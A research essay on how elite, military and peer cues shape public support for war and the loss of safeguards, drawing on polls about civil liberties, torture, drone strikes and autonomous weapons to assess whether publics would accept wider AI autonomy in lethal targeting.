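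People's initial opinions seem to matter at least as much as the division between parties. Democrats and Republicans were 28 points apart on the International Criminal Court, more than on China, the investment tribunal or fossil fuels. Yet even Democratic experts raised Republican agreement by 17 points, perhaps because so few people had agreed to begin with.

The cap-and-trade result fits poorly with the theory of costly messages. By 2012 most Republican politicians opposed the idea, so Republican experts who endorsed it were going against their own side, and Democrats should have found them especially convincing. Instead, Democratic agreement fell by 11 points, although most Democrats already favoured the policy. On Iran, the persuasive message was both costly and from the listeners' own party. Republican experts who advised against an airstrike cut Republican support for one from 58 to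 44 percent, while other experts made no clear difference. More than half of that shift went to "don't know" rather than to opposition.

Public opinion can resist messengers even when the parties agree, as it did over Syria. Guisinger and Saunders repeated that question in late August and early September 2013, when American airstrikes seemed imminent after a chemical attack, and found that no message had any real effect. They suspect that people in both parties were tired of war after Iraq and Afghanistan.

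### When generals speak

Military officers have an advantage over politicians in persuading the public because more people trust officers. Maxey (2025) notes in *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force* that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan widened the gap between public confidence in the military and confidence in elected officials.

In the summer of 2012, James Golby, Kyle Dropp and Peter Feaver asked 5,500 Americans about possible uses of force abroad. They told some respondents that senior officers favoured the action, told others that officers opposed it, and told the rest nothing about the officers' views. Opposition cut public support by seven points, while endorsement added only three, and Republicans responded most, according to *Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes* (2013), a summary from CNAS, the Washington research institute that published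 the study.

In *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, the same team (Golby, Feaver and Dropp, 2018) found the same imbalance in a larger set of experiments, with nearly 12,000 interviews in all. They also examined why officers influence people. The officers' views mainly changed how legitimate a mission seemed and, to a lesser degree, how likely it seemed to succeed, although one might have expected people to treat generals chiefly as judges of what will work.

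These experiments don't show what happens when people know that the president and the officers disagree. Robinson (2018) tested this in *Danger Close*, a Stanford dissertation by an officer at West Point, the US Army's academy. In December 2016 he gave 1,000 Americans short news stories in which a president proposed to intervene abroad, either to defend a small country against Russia or to protect civilians from their own government. He varied the president's party and whether the military stayed silent, agreed or objected. Military objections lowered support by eight points, while agreement raised it by two, too little to distinguish from chance in a survey of that size.

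The objections cut support even when the president was from the respondent's own party, by about seven points among Democrats and nearly 11 among Republicans. Trust in the military made more difference. The effect was nearly three times as large among people with high confidence in the military as among everyone else. High confidence was more common among Republicans (73 percent) than Democrats (46 percent).

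Robinson argues that officers' objections are persuasive partly because officers take a risk by voicing them. American officers are supposed to keep their disagreements with the president private, and those who don't can suffer for it. In 1999 the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs privately reprimanded General Wesley Clark after his public comments on the air war over Kosovo.

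Two of Robinson's results fit this explanation poorly. Retired officers risk far less than serving ones, yet their objections reduced support by about 11 points, compared with about five for a serving commander's public statement and nearly ten for a leaked memo. The differences between the three could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the officers with the most to lose persuaded people most. Officers were also no more persuasive when they backed a humanitarian mission, although Robinson expected them to be, because the military has a reputation for disliking such missions. People may take any open quarrel between the president and the military as a sign of trouble, however much the officer risks.

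Officers can lose this influence if they become party figures. In a separate experiment, Robinson found that political activism by retired officers reduced their credibility only among supporters of the other party. A general who campaigns for a candidate may therefore still persuade supporters of that candidate's party.

### What fellow citizens think

Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff think scholars have paid too much attention to prominent messengers of every kind. In July 2014, while Israel was fighting Hamas in Gaza, leading Democrats and Republicans both took Israel's side, and the Senate unanimously blamed Hamas. The two parties' voters were divided, though they should have agreed if people follow their leaders. The Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues*, a summary of the research that Kertzer co-wrote, cites a Gallup poll in which 65 percent of Republicans but only 31 percent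 of Democrats called Israel's actions justified, while 47 percent of Democrats called them unjustified.

Kertzer and Zeitzoff ran five survey experiments between 2014 and 2016 with about 4,500 American adults. Participants read an invented newspaper article about a foreign policy debate, such as whether to send more forces to Asia in response to China or special forces to fight terrorism in the Middle East. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the views of politicians and ordinary people. In some experiments a veteran member of Congress from one party backed the policy, and in others the two parties agreed or took opposite sides. Participants also learned that most other respondents, or most of those who shared their ideology, supported or opposed the policy. Control groups received no such information.

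Learning what other respondents thought moved people's answers towards the majority in all five experiments. The effect of party leaders varied widely by issue and was weaker among Trump voters and people with little trust in government.

Kertzer and Zeitzoff also asked people about military assertiveness, the belief that force is desirable and effective, and internationalism, the belief that the United States should play a leading role in the world. These general outlooks predicted people's answers better than cues from either politicians or fellow citizens did. On this view, people may know few facts about foreign policy but still have principles they can apply without guidance from politicians.

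Defenders of the elite-cue account can answer parts of this well. Zaller's model already gives predispositions a large role, so evidence that they matter does not refute it. The comparison between principles and cues is also uneven. Kertzer and Zeitzoff could assign cues at random but could only measure people's existing outlooks, and someone who has just said that force works has nearly answered a question about sending troops. A single line in an invented article is also a weak substitute for months of speeches. As for Gaza, Guisinger and Saunders point out that people may not hear a united message even when leaders formally agree, because older disagreements continue to circulate.

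Berinsky's own experiment gives the elite-cue account limited support. In June 2006 he asked Americans about a hypothetical intervention in South Korea. Party cues affected their answers, but information about casualties made no significant difference. However, Guisinger and Saunders note that Democrats became less supportive when Republicans backed the intervention, but did not become more supportive when their own party backed it.

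The result on fellow citizens is harder for a defender of the elite-cue theory to answer, because news that an opinion is widespread seems to have an effect of its own. If polls showed most people opposing a new weapon, reports of those polls could help sustain the opposition even while leading politicians kept quiet. The defender can still say that those citizens first got their opinions from politicians, and Kertzer and Zeitzoff accept that the influence of politicians and that of fellow citizens overlap.

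### How long leaders can define a war

In the first weeks of a war, the government knows far more about it than anyone else, so leaders can describe events much as they like and many people will believe them. Baum and Groeling call this leeway the "elasticity of reality". It shrinks as information accumulates, which lets critics offer a competing description.

If a person judges a war by averaging every report they have heard, each new report matters less than the one before. After four good reports, a single bad one lowers the share of good news from 100 to 80 percent, and five bad ones turn the balance negative. After 99 good reports, a single bad one lowers the share by just one point, and it takes 100 to turn the balance negative. This matches Baum and Groeling's less obvious prediction that events, like speeches, lose their influence over time. Only a sustained change on the ground can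 restore that influence.

Baum and Groeling tested their theory on Iraq with three kinds of data. They analysed news coverage from 2003 to 2007 for what leaders were saying and how reporters described the war. They also ran their own survey of attitudes to Iraq and used more than 200 other opinion surveys, partly broken down by group. They could then compare changes in opinion with both the rhetoric and the fighting, though the two are difficult to separate even with this much data.

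At the start of the Iraq war, the Bush administration had wide latitude to shape how the public saw it. Gershkoff and Kushner found that support was high whether or not people were asked to assume that the troops would find weapons of mass destruction, that thousands of Americans would die or that the war would last more than a year. They doubt that patriotism alone explains this support and attribute most of it to the way the administration presented the war. Within months, the administration's account lost its power to persuade on at least the subject of Iraq's alleged weapons, after the search for them had found nothing.

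Later in the war, after American casualties had been falling for six months, Democrats and independents still thought that the casualty rate had not changed and that the prospects of victory had worsened over the year. Republicans were far more optimistic, Baum reported in *Reporting From Faraway Places* (Nieman Reports). Baum and Groeling's theory can explain why Democrats and independents were slow to recognize the improvement, but the gap between the parties suggests that party loyalty also affected which facts people absorbed.

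Leaders do not always get this early freedom. Most Americans disapproved of the 2026 attack on Iran by its second day, before much evidence about the war could have emerged. A president probably needs some trust already if he is to benefit from knowing more than the public.

### Generals, dissenters and experts on a new weapon

A general who publicly opposed a new weapon would probably lower support for the government by more than an endorsement would raise it, perhaps by seven or eight points compared with two or three. Those estimates come from questions about whether to fight, not about which weapons to use, and in practice other officers would dispute the criticism. Since officers mainly affect whether a mission seems legitimate, a general who called the weapon wrong might reduce support more than one who called it unreliable. Serving generals are unlikely to say either in public, so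 most military critics would be retired. That should not make them much less persuasive unless people already see them as partisans.

The views of ordinary soldiers may matter too. In *Do Soldiers Get a Say*, Krebs, Ralston and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that people are more willing to support a mission if they believe the soldiers want to go. A government could use this to win support for a weapon if soldiers said it would keep them alive.

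Members of the governing party who opposed the weapon would have their greatest effect on the party's own voters, and journalists usually give disputes inside a governing party prominent coverage. But most Republicans stayed with Trump over Iran even when well-known figures in his movement condemned the war, so a few dissenters may not sway many of their party's voters. The government would gain most from an endorsement by leading members of the opposition, who could reassure the voters least inclined to trust it.

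Technical experts would have the most influence before the parties took sides. Nonpartisan experts shifted opinion by 16 to 23 points on the trade and currency questions, but by no more than five on cap and trade and Iran. Their motives would also matter. In three experiments reported in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, Robison found that people follow their party much less when they learn that lobbyists or donors were behind its position. Experts whose employers sell the weapon could expect similar suspicion, while an AI company that gave up a contract over the weapon would be losing money by taking its position.

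A government might also control the public account of an AI weapon for longer than it can control the account of the war as a whole. Casualties and fuel prices become public whatever the government wants. But whether a person or a machine chose a particular target may appear only in military records, and critics would have little evidence to dispute the official account until someone leaked those records or an investigation forced their release.

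## Whether wartime publics accept the loss of safeguards

How well a messenger persuades people also depends on what he asks them to give up. Most Americans opposed torturing suspected terrorists during George W. Bush's presidency, yet most approved of killing them from the air under Barack Obama. In both cases, and when it restricted civil liberties after September 11, 2001, the government said security required loosening a rule that protects people.

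### Civil liberties after September 11

The Bush administration wanted wider powers to search, monitor and detain people. Congress approved some in the Patriot Act of October 2001, and Vice President Dick Cheney said that month that many of the new security measures would be permanent. The Democratic Party had traditionally defended civil liberties but was "notoriously silent", according to the political scientist Darren Davis in the introduction to his book *Negative Liberty*. Many of the new powers came not from Congress but from executive orders, or from rule changes that agencies announced quietly in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

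Davis and Brian Silver surveyed about 1,450 Americans by telephone between November 2001 and January 2002. Nearly everyone supports civil liberties in the abstract, so they made people choose between a liberty and a security measure, with no middle option. One question asked whether the authorities should hold noncitizens suspected of belonging to a terrorist organisation for as long as it takes, or hold nobody for long without a formal charge. They interviewed 679 of the respondents again in 2003 and 349 of them in 2004. The table gives the percentage who chose the civil liberty.

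| Safeguard | Winter 2001–02 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation of nonviolent protesters | 90 | 92 | 90 |
| No racial profiling | 82 | 81 | 80 |
| No searches without a warrant | 75 | 77 | 74 |
| No monitoring of calls and email | 65 | 61 | 67 |
| Civil liberties in general | 55 | 50 | 54 |
| No indefinite detention of noncitizens | 51 | 57 | 61 |
| No national identity card | 46 | 42 | 42 |
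| Teachers may criticise anti-terrorism policy in class | 38 | 50 | 53 |
| No guilt by association with a terrorist group | 28 | 25 | 25 |

The university announced the first results under the title *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002), which fits six of the nine rows. KFF said of its survey with National Public Radio and Harvard that the vast majority would give up some civil liberties to fight terrorism. Both descriptions can be right, because in the first Davis and Silver survey fewer than 1 percent chose security every time and only 8 percent chose civil liberties every time.

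Some of these opinions were easy to shift. Interviewers told people who favoured indefinite detention that innocent people could be locked up for a very long time without charge, and 42 percent moved towards protecting civil liberties. They told opponents of detention that it would prevent other crimes, and 43 percent moved towards security. Opinion on racial profiling was much firmer. When interviewers told opponents of profiling that people from certain backgrounds were more likely to commit crimes, only 14 percent moved towards accepting it. Many people seem to have treated detention as a practical question but thought profiling was morally wrong.

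Concern about another attack on the country and trust in the federal government both made people more willing to give up civil liberties. Davis estimates that people who felt no threat and never trusted the government chose the civil liberty 67 to 72 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 50 percent for people who felt threatened and always trusted it.

Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, report that fear and trust interact, and that people with little trust are less willing to trade civil liberties for security. If fear hardly moved such people, a distrusted leader would gain little by warning them of danger. However, the evidence for the interaction in Davis's book is weak. In his main regression, each step up a four-point scale of concern lowers support for civil liberties by 4.7 points, and each step up a seven-point scale of trust lowers it by 1.1. Across both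 full scales, these separate effects add up to about 21 points (3 × 4.7 + 6 × 1.1), which is roughly the whole gap between the least concerned and trusting people and the most concerned and trusting. The interaction effect is smaller than its standard error. Frightened people who distrust the government may well give up some liberties too, though fewer than frightened people who trust it.

Fear fell only slightly over the next three years. Among people the team interviewed again, 80 percent were still concerned about another attack in 2004, compared with 85 percent in the first survey. Trust in the federal government fell more. At the end of 2001, 51 percent trusted it to do what is right most of the time or always, but only 36 percent of the new respondents in 2004 did. Trust also predicted who changed their minds. People who had trusted the government more in 2001 were more willing a year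 later to trade liberties for security, while neither their earlier fear nor a change in it made a clear difference.

Between the first survey and the last, support for civil liberties rose by 10 points on detention and 15 on teachers' right to criticise policy, but no other answer in the table changed by more than four points. Davis's publisher therefore overstates the result somewhat in calling it a revival of support for civil liberties. Most people still thought that the Patriot Act made them safer (62 percent in 2003 and 58 percent in 2004), although the share who thought it reduced their liberties rose from 40 to 46 percent.

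Other polls show a larger change over a longer period. Newser's *One in Four Would Trade Rights for Security* reports that 47 percent of Americans told Gallup in January 2002 that they would give up basic civil liberties for security, but about 25 percent said so in a later poll. AP-NORC's *Civil liberties and security* (2021) found nearly two-thirds willing to sacrifice rights and freedoms to fight terrorism in 2011, and just over half in 2015 and 2021. Willingness fell in both series, though the levels are not comparable because giving up "basic civil liberties" sounds like a greater sacrifice.

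Berinsky argues that people judged restrictions on civil liberties after September 11 using the same kinds of judgment as in peacetime. Some figures in Davis's book support him. In April 1995, the month of the Oklahoma City bombing, 57 percent of Americans said they would give up some civil liberties if that were necessary to curb terrorism, and 58 percent still said so in August 1996. In the first months after September 11, fear predicted people's answers as strongly as ideology did, but by 2003 fear had lost most of its influence and ideology had become the strongest predictor. The political scientist Bruce Russett points out in a review for the Independent Institute that party loyalty mattered little at first and much more later. The peacetime pattern therefore seems to have returned within about a year. A government that wanted fear to outweigh ideology would probably have to act within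 that time.

### Torture

The Bush administration denied that it tortured anyone and never asked Americans to accept torture by that name. Its lawyers wrote memos arguing that "enhanced interrogation techniques" such as waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning, were not torture. The CIA used these methods in secret. Public debate grew in 2004, after photographs emerged of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Cheney defended the CIA's methods, but their critics included the Republican senator John McCain, whom the North Vietnamese had tortured as a prisoner of war. According to The American Conservative's *Torture and Public Opinion*, McCain doubted that some of them worked and thought they put the country's honour at risk.

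In *U.S. Public Opinion on Torture, 2001–2009*, Gronke, Rejali and colleagues collected 32 polls covering about 30,000 people. On average, 55 percent opposed torture and 41 percent favoured it. Opponents led by 53 to 45 percent even in the earliest poll, from October 2001, when Bush's approval was close to its record high. None of the 27 polls up to January 2009 found a majority in favour, and 22 found a majority against. The questions made it easy to say yes, since they stated or implied that the suspect had information that could save American lives and that torture would extract it.

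The polls are good evidence that people can rally behind a president without supporting everything done in the name of security. They are weaker evidence that people resisted their leaders, because someone who told a pollster that torture was wrong was agreeing with what Bush said in public. Polls that described the methods without calling them torture are a better test. Opposition to waterboarding ranged from 58 to 81 percent across polls. In one survey, some respondents were told there was a strong chance the prisoner had critical information about a possible attack on the United States, and more of them still opposed than supported eight of the eleven techniques. Sleep deprivation was among the few that attracted much support.

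Vague wording helped the government more than an assurance that the methods would work. In a 2009 Gallup poll that named no technique and did not use the word "torture", 55 percent favoured "harsh interrogation".

Most soldiers and Marines serving in Iraq also did not want the safeguard against torture removed. In 2006, 56 percent of Marines and 59 percent of Army soldiers there said that torture was unjustified even to save the life of a fellow Marine or soldier.

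Many politicians and journalists nevertheless believed that most Americans supported torture. Gronke and colleagues suspect that supporters of torture misled themselves and then others. Just before the 2008 election, they surveyed 1,000 people about their own views and what they thought the average American believed. Nearly two-thirds overestimated support for torture. The 15 percent who thought torture was often justified believed that more than a third of the country agreed with them, while the 29 percent who thought it was never justified judged public opinion fairly accurately. Such mistakes can weaken resistance, because politicians may not speak up for a majority they don't know exists.

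Support for torture grew after Obama ended the programme in January 2009. In polls by ABC News and *The Washington Post*, it rose from 40 percent that month to 48 percent in April. In polls by the Pew Research Center, it rose from 44 percent in February to 54 percent in November. A table by Gronke and colleagues shows majorities in favour of torture in June and November 2009, although they say at one point that no majority favoured it in the nine years. They note that Cheney was again defending the methods in public, and they think torture had become a way for Republicans to show that they were tough on security.

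The shift was still evident in December 2014, when a Senate committee published a critical report on the CIA programme. Brookings' *Americans Have Taken Ownership of the CIA's Interrogation Program* describes several polls that found majority support for what the agency had done, including 51 percent in a poll for NBC and *The Wall Street Journal*. HuffPost reports another poll that month in which 49 percent said that the CIA's treatment of prisoners amounted to torture and 38 percent said that it did not, so people were not simply accepting the official description of the methods.

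Elite cues explain this later shift better than they explain the original opposition. A majority opposed torture in late 2001, long before leading politicians argued about it, so most people were probably applying a principle they already held. But that opposition weakened after prominent Republicans openly defended the methods, even though the country faced no new attack on the scale of September 11. People may also find it easier to approve of something a government has already done and stopped doing.

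### Drone strikes

The United States has used armed drones against suspected terrorists since at least 2001, but pollsters began asking Americans about the drones only around 2011, as Christopher Davis (2019) notes in a dissertation. Nearly 70 percent approved at first. By late 2014 the United States had carried out 500 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, where it was not openly at war.

The safeguards at stake mainly protected foreigners. They required a government to respect other countries' borders, establish that a person was a combatant before killing him, and avoid excessive harm to civilians. Leaders of both parties supported the strikes, so the main critics were the United Nations and groups such as Human Rights Watch. Support remained high in polls from 2011 to 2014. Without polls from the first decade, nobody can say whether the public would have objected at the start or whether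 opinion later returned to an earlier level.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, suspected that polls made the drone programme sound better than it was. A typical question asked about using drones to kill "suspected members of Al Qaeda and other terrorists", which left out doubts about who the targets really were. She tested other wordings in an experiment she describes for Good Authority. With a standard question, 52 percent supported the strikes. Support was 29 percent among people who also read that the government might be targeting people who merely behaved like terrorists, for example by meeting with community elders, and 27 percent among those who read that the strikes often caused civilian casualties. Doubts about whether American or international law authorised the strikes made no significant difference.

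Kreps recruited her participants through an online service whose users tend to be younger and more liberal than other Americans, so the 52 percent is not a national estimate. She and her co-author Geoffrey Wallace reweighted the sample to match the parties' actual support and found similar effects. Charles Dunlap, a law professor, also objected to the claim that strikes "often" killed civilians. In Just Security's *Public Opinion, International Law, and Drone Strikes*, Kreps and Wallace reply that civilians made up about 7 percent of the dead even by a low estimate.

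OpenGlobalRights' *International law and US public support for drone strikes* reports a second experiment, run in September 2013 on a representative sample of about 2,000 adults. This time the arguments were attributed to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the United Nations or a human rights group. Support fell by six to eight points when critics said that the strikes violated other countries' sovereignty or did too little to protect civilians. Criticism of the strikes' military effectiveness had about half as much effect, and the Joint Chiefs' arguments in favour added little support.

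The effect in the first experiment was about three times as large, probably because people read the objections as part of the question rather than as one side's opinion. In a real dispute the government would answer its critics, so six to eight points is the better guide. An effect of that size would still have left opinion fairly evenly split.

A government that promotes a weapon as accurate may give critics another advantage, because the public may react worse to each mistake. Just Security's *Social Science Data on Public Reactions to Drone Strikes and Civilian Casualties* describes an experiment in which James Igoe Walsh told people about an American attack on militants in Pakistan and varied how precise the weapons were. The outcome of the attack was the same in every version, but people who had expected fewer civilian deaths expressed more regret and less satisfaction.

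In an experiment by Kreps, Paul Lushenko and Shyam Raman, drone strikes gained public support and legitimacy when an international body had approved them (Hanchett 2022, *International approval shapes public perceptions of drone warfare*). France submits its strikes to the United Nations, but the United States typically does not.

Obama said in May 2013 that the secrecy and precision of drone strikes could shield the government "from the public scrutiny that a troop deployment invites". The Just Security article on Walsh's work argues instead that secrecy leads people to fear the worst. The history of the drone programme fits Obama's view better. For about ten years the strikes were so little discussed that no pollster asked about them, and when pollsters did ask, most people approved. Secrecy could still damage public support after a leak, but the experiments tested only objections to the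 strikes, so they don't show how people would react to learning that officials had hidden them.

### A change that nobody announces

Wider AI autonomy would resemble the drone programme more than the other two cases. The safeguard is a military procedure, most of the people it protects live abroad, and few voters have seen it applied. People tend to defend a safeguard more strongly when they can imagine needing it. In the first Davis and Silver survey, African Americans chose the civil liberty 67 percent of the time and white Americans 58 percent, a difference that Davis links partly to distrust of the authorities. An American who reads about a targeting system used overseas has little reason to feel threatened by it.

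The resemblance would be weaker if people thought it wrong in itself for a machine to choose whom to kill. Their opposition might then be as firm as it was on racial profiling, and experiments on autonomous weapons give some idea of whether it is that firm. But even people who are firmly opposed need to recognise what they are opposing, and the removal of human approval has no common name, unlike torture, which was an old and familiar wrong. A government could call it faster targeting or supervised defence, and the "harsh interrogation" poll suggests that such phrases would help win support as long as nobody described what the system did.

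The government might also say nothing. Congress had to vote on the Patriot Act, and even the less conspicuous changes after 2001 included notices that a lawyer or reporter could find. An order that widened the autonomy of weapons already in service could be classified, so there might be no notice. The public then could not resist until the practice was established.

Public acceptance of wider autonomy would depend heavily on how people first heard of it. Americans learned about drones largely through reports of dead terrorists, and about the abuse at Abu Ghraib through photographs of victims. If people first heard that an autonomous system had successfully defended an American base, most might accept wider autonomy as they had accepted drones. If they first heard that a system officials had never mentioned had killed a family, critics could begin with the objection that reduced support for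 drone strikes the most.

Even then, opposition in polls might change little. A critic reviewing Berinsky's book in *Times Higher Education* in 2009 pointed out that most Americans no longer thought the war in Afghanistan worth fighting, yet Obama could consider expanding it because there was no powerful antiwar movement. Opposing a war in a poll takes far less commitment than demonstrating against it. Americans opposed torture by similar margins for most of the years the CIA ran its torture programme, which ended only when a new president took office.

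## What people think of autonomous weapons

Most people say they oppose fully autonomous weapons when pollsters describe them in a sentence or two. A government that announced wider AI autonomy would therefore start with a majority opposed in principle, but polls from 2026 suggest that many of the same people would accept some of these weapons in practice.

### The early polls

In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about leaving lethal targeting decisions to machines. She reported on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that 55 percent opposed autonomous weapons, with nearly 40 percent of the sample strongly opposed. Another 26 percent were at least somewhat in favour, and 18 percent were not sure. Horowitz later published survey data that pointed the other way. Carpenter criticised the data in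 *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), and Horowitz defended them in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016).

Opposition was strongest among well-educated and well-informed people and those with military ties. This would be awkward for a government, since well-informed people are often the hardest to win over and soldiers could best vouch for a new weapon. But the military result is shaky, because Carpenter found the most opposition among active-duty troops, and a representative sample of 1,000 can include only a handful of them. In the answers she had analysed, supporters' most common reason was that the weapons would protect American troops.

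Ipsos polled people in many more countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants the weapons banned. Average opposition rose from 56 percent in January 2017 to 61 percent in late 2018, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose ... Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019). Two years later, when Ipsos questioned 20,505 adults in 28 countries, opposition was still 61 percent, with 21 percent in support and 17 percent undecided. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports majority support only in India.

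The average held steady, but opposition in South Korea fell from 74 to 65 percent between the last two polls. Stop Killer Robots reported that opposition in the United States was 55 percent in the final poll, the same figure Carpenter found seven years earlier.

Before asking for an opinion, Ipsos told people that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. That was true, but it may have prompted moral doubts. Ipsos then asked about using the weapons in war, without mentioning an enemy who had them or soldiers whose lives they might save. The polls therefore show how people react to the idea of the weapons alone, not to the way a wartime government would present them.

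### Nine countries in 2026

Jungherr and colleagues asked about six military uses of AI instead of one. Three do not directly involve killing: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three are identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attacks during a battle, and running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. People rated how appropriate each use was, from 1 to 7. The study's main text dates the survey to January 2026, but interviewing continued until March 2, so a few people may have answered after the attack on Iran.

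The autonomous defence system received the lowest rating in every country. Americans gave an average of 5.22 to finding supply routes, 4.85 to identifying targets, 4.83 to suggesting attacks and 4.31 to the autonomous system. They rated software that finds targets before a raid almost the same as software that proposes attacks in the middle of a battle, but rated the system that acts without a human about half a point lower.

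The table shows average ratings for two of the lethal uses alongside average agreement, also on a scale from 1 to 7, that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. The last column gives the percentage of respondents who did not rate the autonomous system.

| Country | AI identifies air strike targets | AI defence system acts alone | Machines should never decide | No rating for the autonomous system |
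|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 | 10 |
| China | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 | 10 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 | 20 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 | 25 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 | 33 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 | 22 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 | 15 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 | 25 |
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 | 23 |

Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint of their 1-to-7 scale as 3.5, but it is 4. The mistake makes little difference to their conclusions. Only the British average for the autonomous system falls below 4, and its margin of error is about ±0.14, so British opinion may have been evenly balanced. Differences between countries are approximate because people in different places may use the same scale differently.

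An average near the middle can mean that most people hold moderate views or that they disagree sharply. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average, was 1.97 for the American ratings of the autonomous system. It would be 2 if equal numbers of people had chosen each of the seven points. Many Americans must therefore have found the system quite unacceptable, while many others had few objections. People in Taiwan agreed more with one another, with a standard deviation of 1.37.

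These ratings are for a defensive weapon. Jungherr and colleagues expect an offensive one to meet more opposition on principle. This is plausible, but they did not test it. A government could try to limit such opposition by announcing its new policy as a way to defend bases and cities.

### Which attitudes go with support

The study also examined which people support military AI. The coefficients below show how many points higher or lower support is, on the seven-point scale, among people who score one point higher on another attitude but are alike in everything else the model includes.

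| Attitude | All six uses | Autonomous defence system only |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Military force is acceptable (hawkishness) | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| AI is risky | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| International rules and institutions work | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Lethal autonomy is wrong in principle | −0.01 | −0.13 |

Principled opposition has almost no connection with support for military AI as a whole. It matters for the autonomous system, but less than one might expect. The model predicts a gap of about 0.8 points (6 × 0.13) in ratings of the system between people at opposite ends of the principled-opposition scale, compared with 3.2 points between people who see no benefit in AI and those who see a great deal. Many people evidently endorse the principle without applying it to a system that defends their own side. Hawkishness matters only about half as much for the autonomous system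 as for military AI as a whole, so a government could not count on every voter who favours a strong military to support the system.

Jungherr and colleagues found that people who worry about AI's risks were slightly more supportive, the opposite of what they had predicted. Some of these people may think that their own country needs a dangerous technology because its rivals will have it. If so, warnings about AI could help a government argue that autonomous weapons are necessary. Others may regard AI as powerful, for good and ill. Some respondents may also choose high numbers whatever the question, which would help explain why support rises with belief in AI's benefits, belief in its risks and confidence in international institutions. A survey taken once cannot separate these explanations or show that any attitude causes another.

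The importance of perceived benefits suggests that people judge military AI partly by what they think of AI in everyday life. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. If the connection is causal, annoyance with AI at work or school could reduce support for AI weapons even if no one argues against them.

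Differences between age groups fit this idea. In the last Ipsos poll, 54 percent of people under 35 opposed autonomous weapons, compared with 69 percent of those aged 50 to 74. In the nine-country study, older people were slightly more supportive than younger people with similar attitudes. In the Quinnipiac poll of Americans, the youngest adults opposed the military's use of AI to select targets, 69 to 24 percent, while the oldest supported it, 47 to 32. The questions and countries differ, but young people seem to have gone from the most likely supporters of these weapons to among their firmest critics.

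None of the nine countries was fighting for its territory when the survey began. Jungherr and colleagues left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have had far more reason to think about how such weapons might help or harm them.

### American polls on human control

Americans appeared considerably more hostile to AI targeting in the Quinnipiac poll than in the nine-country study. In the March 2026 poll, 51 percent opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36 percent supported it. In the nine-country study, a few weeks earlier, the average American rating for using AI to identify air strike targets was well above the midpoint. "Select" may suggest that the machine makes the choice, whereas "identify potential targets" leaves room for an officer to reject it. Quinnipiac also polled people by telephone three weeks into an unpopular war in which the military was using AI. Republicans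 supported the practice by 56 to 27 percent and Democrats opposed it by 72 to 20, a division much like the one over the war.

People are even more cautious about AI-controlled weapons. In a late February poll, only 21 percent of Americans favoured deploying them, while 49 percent favoured researching but not deploying them, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026).

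Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from that autumn in which about eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI in general under human control. Slightly less than half said the same about competing with China, although Republicans did so more often than Democrats. An appeal to rivals' conduct would therefore start with less public support than an appeal for human control.

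But hardly anyone opposes human control in the abstract, just as hardly anyone opposes civil liberties. AP-NORC did not ask people to choose between keeping a human in charge and winning a battle. A Quinnipiac University Poll in September did include a trade-off, and 86 percent still wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Slower development in peacetime is a mild drawback, though, compared with what a government at war might describe.

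CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52 percent said humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent said autonomous AI agents. The larger group might care more about who orders a strike than about whether an officer approves each target.

### Moral and conditional opponents

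Opponents of autonomous weapons object to different things. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that the stability of people's views depends on whether those views are moral convictions and whether they concern the nature of the weapon or its results. These two distinctions produce four kinds of reasoning.

People may oppose autonomous weapons for different reasons, and evidence about how the weapons perform would address only some of them. Good evidence that a weapon was reliable and killed fewer civilians than soldiers do could win over someone who expects the software to break down, and perhaps someone who thinks it is wrong to put civilians at risk and assumes that the machines will. It would be irrelevant to someone who thinks it is degrading for a machine to kill anyone, however accurate it is. Someone who has no moral objection but dislikes the idea of a weapon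 without an operator might get used to it.

Ben's case matters most for reading polls because he has a strong moral conviction and could still come to support the weapon. Horowitz and Maxey tested their categories in two rounds of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. Moral conviction was common, but opponents reasoned in different ways, and some people's views depended on results, especially whether the weapons protected civilians.

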